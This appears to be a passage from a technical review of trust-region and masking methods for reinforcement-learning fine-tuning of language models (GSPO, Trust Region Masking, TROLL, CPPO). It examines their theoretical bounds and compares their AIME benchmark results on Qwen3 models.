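$$1 - \frac{|\pi_{\text{new}} - \pi_{\text{roll}}|}{\delta},$$

where $\delta$ is the threshold. The factor reaches zero at the threshold and turns negative beyond it. For the fall from 0.99 to 0.80 with a threshold of 0.15, it is −0.27, so the update pushes the probability back up. *BandPO* adapts the limits to how likely each token already is, which gives rare tokens more room.

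### Judging whole answers

Group sequence policy optimization (GSPO), published in 2025, clips each answer as a unit. It uses the geometric mean of the token ratios instead of their product. The mean stays close to 1 even for long answers, but unlike the product, it is not the correct weight for the answer. It can also stay close to 1 when individual tokens change a lot, since a ratio of 10 on one token cancels a ratio of 0.1 on another.

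Li and colleagues propose Trust Region Masking, which discards an answer if the KL divergence at any of its tokens exceeds a threshold. They calculate the divergence exactly by storing the inference engine's full next-token distributions. They tested the method with GRPO on a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters. PPO's clipping made training less stable than token-level importance weights alone. Masking kept training stable with a limit of either 0.05 on the largest token divergence or 0.001 on the average. Looser limits of 0.1 on the largest and 0.002 on the average failed separately but worked together. All these thresholds are far above the 0.0001 in the worked case. At 0.05, the Pinsker-Marginal bound for 4,096 tokens is about 2,600.

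Li and colleagues object to masking single tokens because it removes terms from the loss without changing the two policies, so policies that differed too much still do. The same is true of masking whole answers, as they acknowledge in a later remark. Their theorem assumes that the limit holds after every prefix the policy can reach. The bound applies only if this assumption is true, however few answers the mask removes, and if it is true, the mask removes nothing.

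Given this remark, masking still has two uses. It makes the gradient less noisy by discarding extreme samples, and its acceptance rate tests the assumption. Li and colleagues recommend an acceptance rate above 70 per cent, but at 70 per cent the rejected 30 per cent of answers already show that the assumption is false.

Accepting every answer would not prove the assumption either. Suppose the policies differ greatly after one prefix that appears in one answer in a million. A batch of 512 answers would miss that prefix 99.95 per cent of the time, so a trainer cannot verify the assumption by sampling. The paper uses such a prefix to prove that a small divergence between whole answers does not limit the largest divergence at a single token. The unseen prefix may be harmless, though. If the whole-answer KL divergence is 0.01, Pinsker's inequality limits any fall in the average of a reward between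 0 and 1 to about 0.07, whatever happens after rare prefixes. This protects against a large loss but does not guarantee a gain. The program also applies the mask before the gradient step and, unlike TRPO with its line search, does not check the resulting policy.

An appendix gives a bound without the assumption:

$$\eta(\pi_{\text{new}}) - \eta(\pi_{\text{roll}}) \;\ge\; L_{\text{masked}} - B - r - V.$$

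Here $L_{\text{masked}}$ is the surrogate for accepted answers, $B$ bounds its error, $r$ is the share of rejected answers, and $V$ is the total variation distance between the policies' whole answers. The right side is never positive. The reward from accepted answers can rise by at most $V$, so $L_{\text{masked}}$ is at most $V + B$, and the right side is at most $-r$. The bound therefore can't guarantee improvement, although Li and colleagues present it as a guarantee whenever the right side is positive.

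### Projections and prefix budgets

*TROLL* (Becker, Freymuth and colleagues, 2026) enforces a KL limit directly by projecting the network's next-token probabilities, during training, onto the set of distributions that satisfy the limit. The projection is differentiable, so the network can learn through it, and it covers only the most important tokens to save computation. The group comes from robot learning, and one member, Gerhard Neumann, had worked on extending Relative Entropy Policy Search.

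In the station model, for example, the full update changes the first-word probabilities from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.8, 0.1). The distribution nearest to that update with a KL divergence of at most 0.05 from the old one is about (0.56, 0.32, 0.12). This takes the projected distribution as the first argument of both the divergence being minimized and the one being bounded.

TROLL learned faster and more stably than PPO-style clipping on mathematics and programming tasks, and reached higher success rates. However, the deployed model runs without the projection, so it stays within the limit only as far as the network's own probabilities do. A per-token limit also does not stop small changes from accumulating over a long answer.

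Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, address this accumulation. In the derivation above, the possible error from changing a token is proportional to the number of tokens still to come, so early changes are the most dangerous. Their method, cumulative prefix-divergence policy optimization (CPPO), adds two rules to DPPO:

1. The threshold on total variation starts at 0.15 or 0.2, depending on the model, and loosens by a quarter towards the end of the answer.
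2. A budget limits the weighted average distance over every prefix, for example to 0.015. When earlier tokens exceed the budget, the threshold for the next token tightens.

In the improvement bound, the budget replaces one of the two factors of $D$. For an answer of 8,000 tokens with a threshold of 0.15 and a budget of 0.015, this reduces the penalty from 2.9 million to 360,000, but the penalty still grows with the square of the answer's length. The proof also assumes that the two policies satisfy both limits at every token, and masking gradients cannot ensure this.

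Mao and colleagues compared most of these methods on four Qwen3 models. The scores are percentages of problems solved in three years of the AIME mathematics competition, taken at each method's best point during training.

| Method | 1.7 billion parameters | 1.7 billion, pretrained only | 8 billion, pretrained only | 30 billion, mixture of experts, pretrained only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with Clip-Higher | 27.9 | 8.9 | 24.0 | 38.2 |
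| CISPO | 28.8 | 11.9 | 29.6 | collapsed |
| DPPO | 28.2 | 10.9 | 28.9 | 49.2 |
| Trust Region Masking, largest divergence | 25.2 | 9.7 | 26.7 | 20.3 |
| Trust Region Masking, average divergence | 26.9 | 11.7 | 28.0 | 49.0 |
| CPPO | 31.9 | 12.8 | 31.1 | 54.8 |

CPPO beat DPPO on every model, although both used the same measure of distance and the same starting threshold. The three competitions have 90 problems in total, so the smallest of these gaps amounts to less than two problems and the largest to five. Picking each method's best point on the same problems also inflates all the scores somewhat. In a further experiment, shuffling CPPO's thresholds among positions lowered performance, which supports the emphasis on early tokens.

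CISPO came second on both small models, ahead of DPPO, so a trust region is not always necessary for good results. But CISPO collapsed on the largest model, which shows the risk of training without one. Masking by the largest divergence gave the worst completed run on that model, well below GRPO. Li and colleagues had written in their ICML summary that Trust Region Masking "completely eliminates training collapse".

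Answer length may explain part of this result, since the largest model wrote up to 16,000 tokens. If each token has a one in 10,000 chance of exceeding the threshold, the mask keeps 90 per cent of 1,000-token answers but only 20 per cent of 16,000-token ones. Li and colleagues recognise this bias against long reasoning and propose versions that average the error over an answer. Averaging treats long and short answers more equally, but it does not limit the largest divergence, on which their bounds depend.
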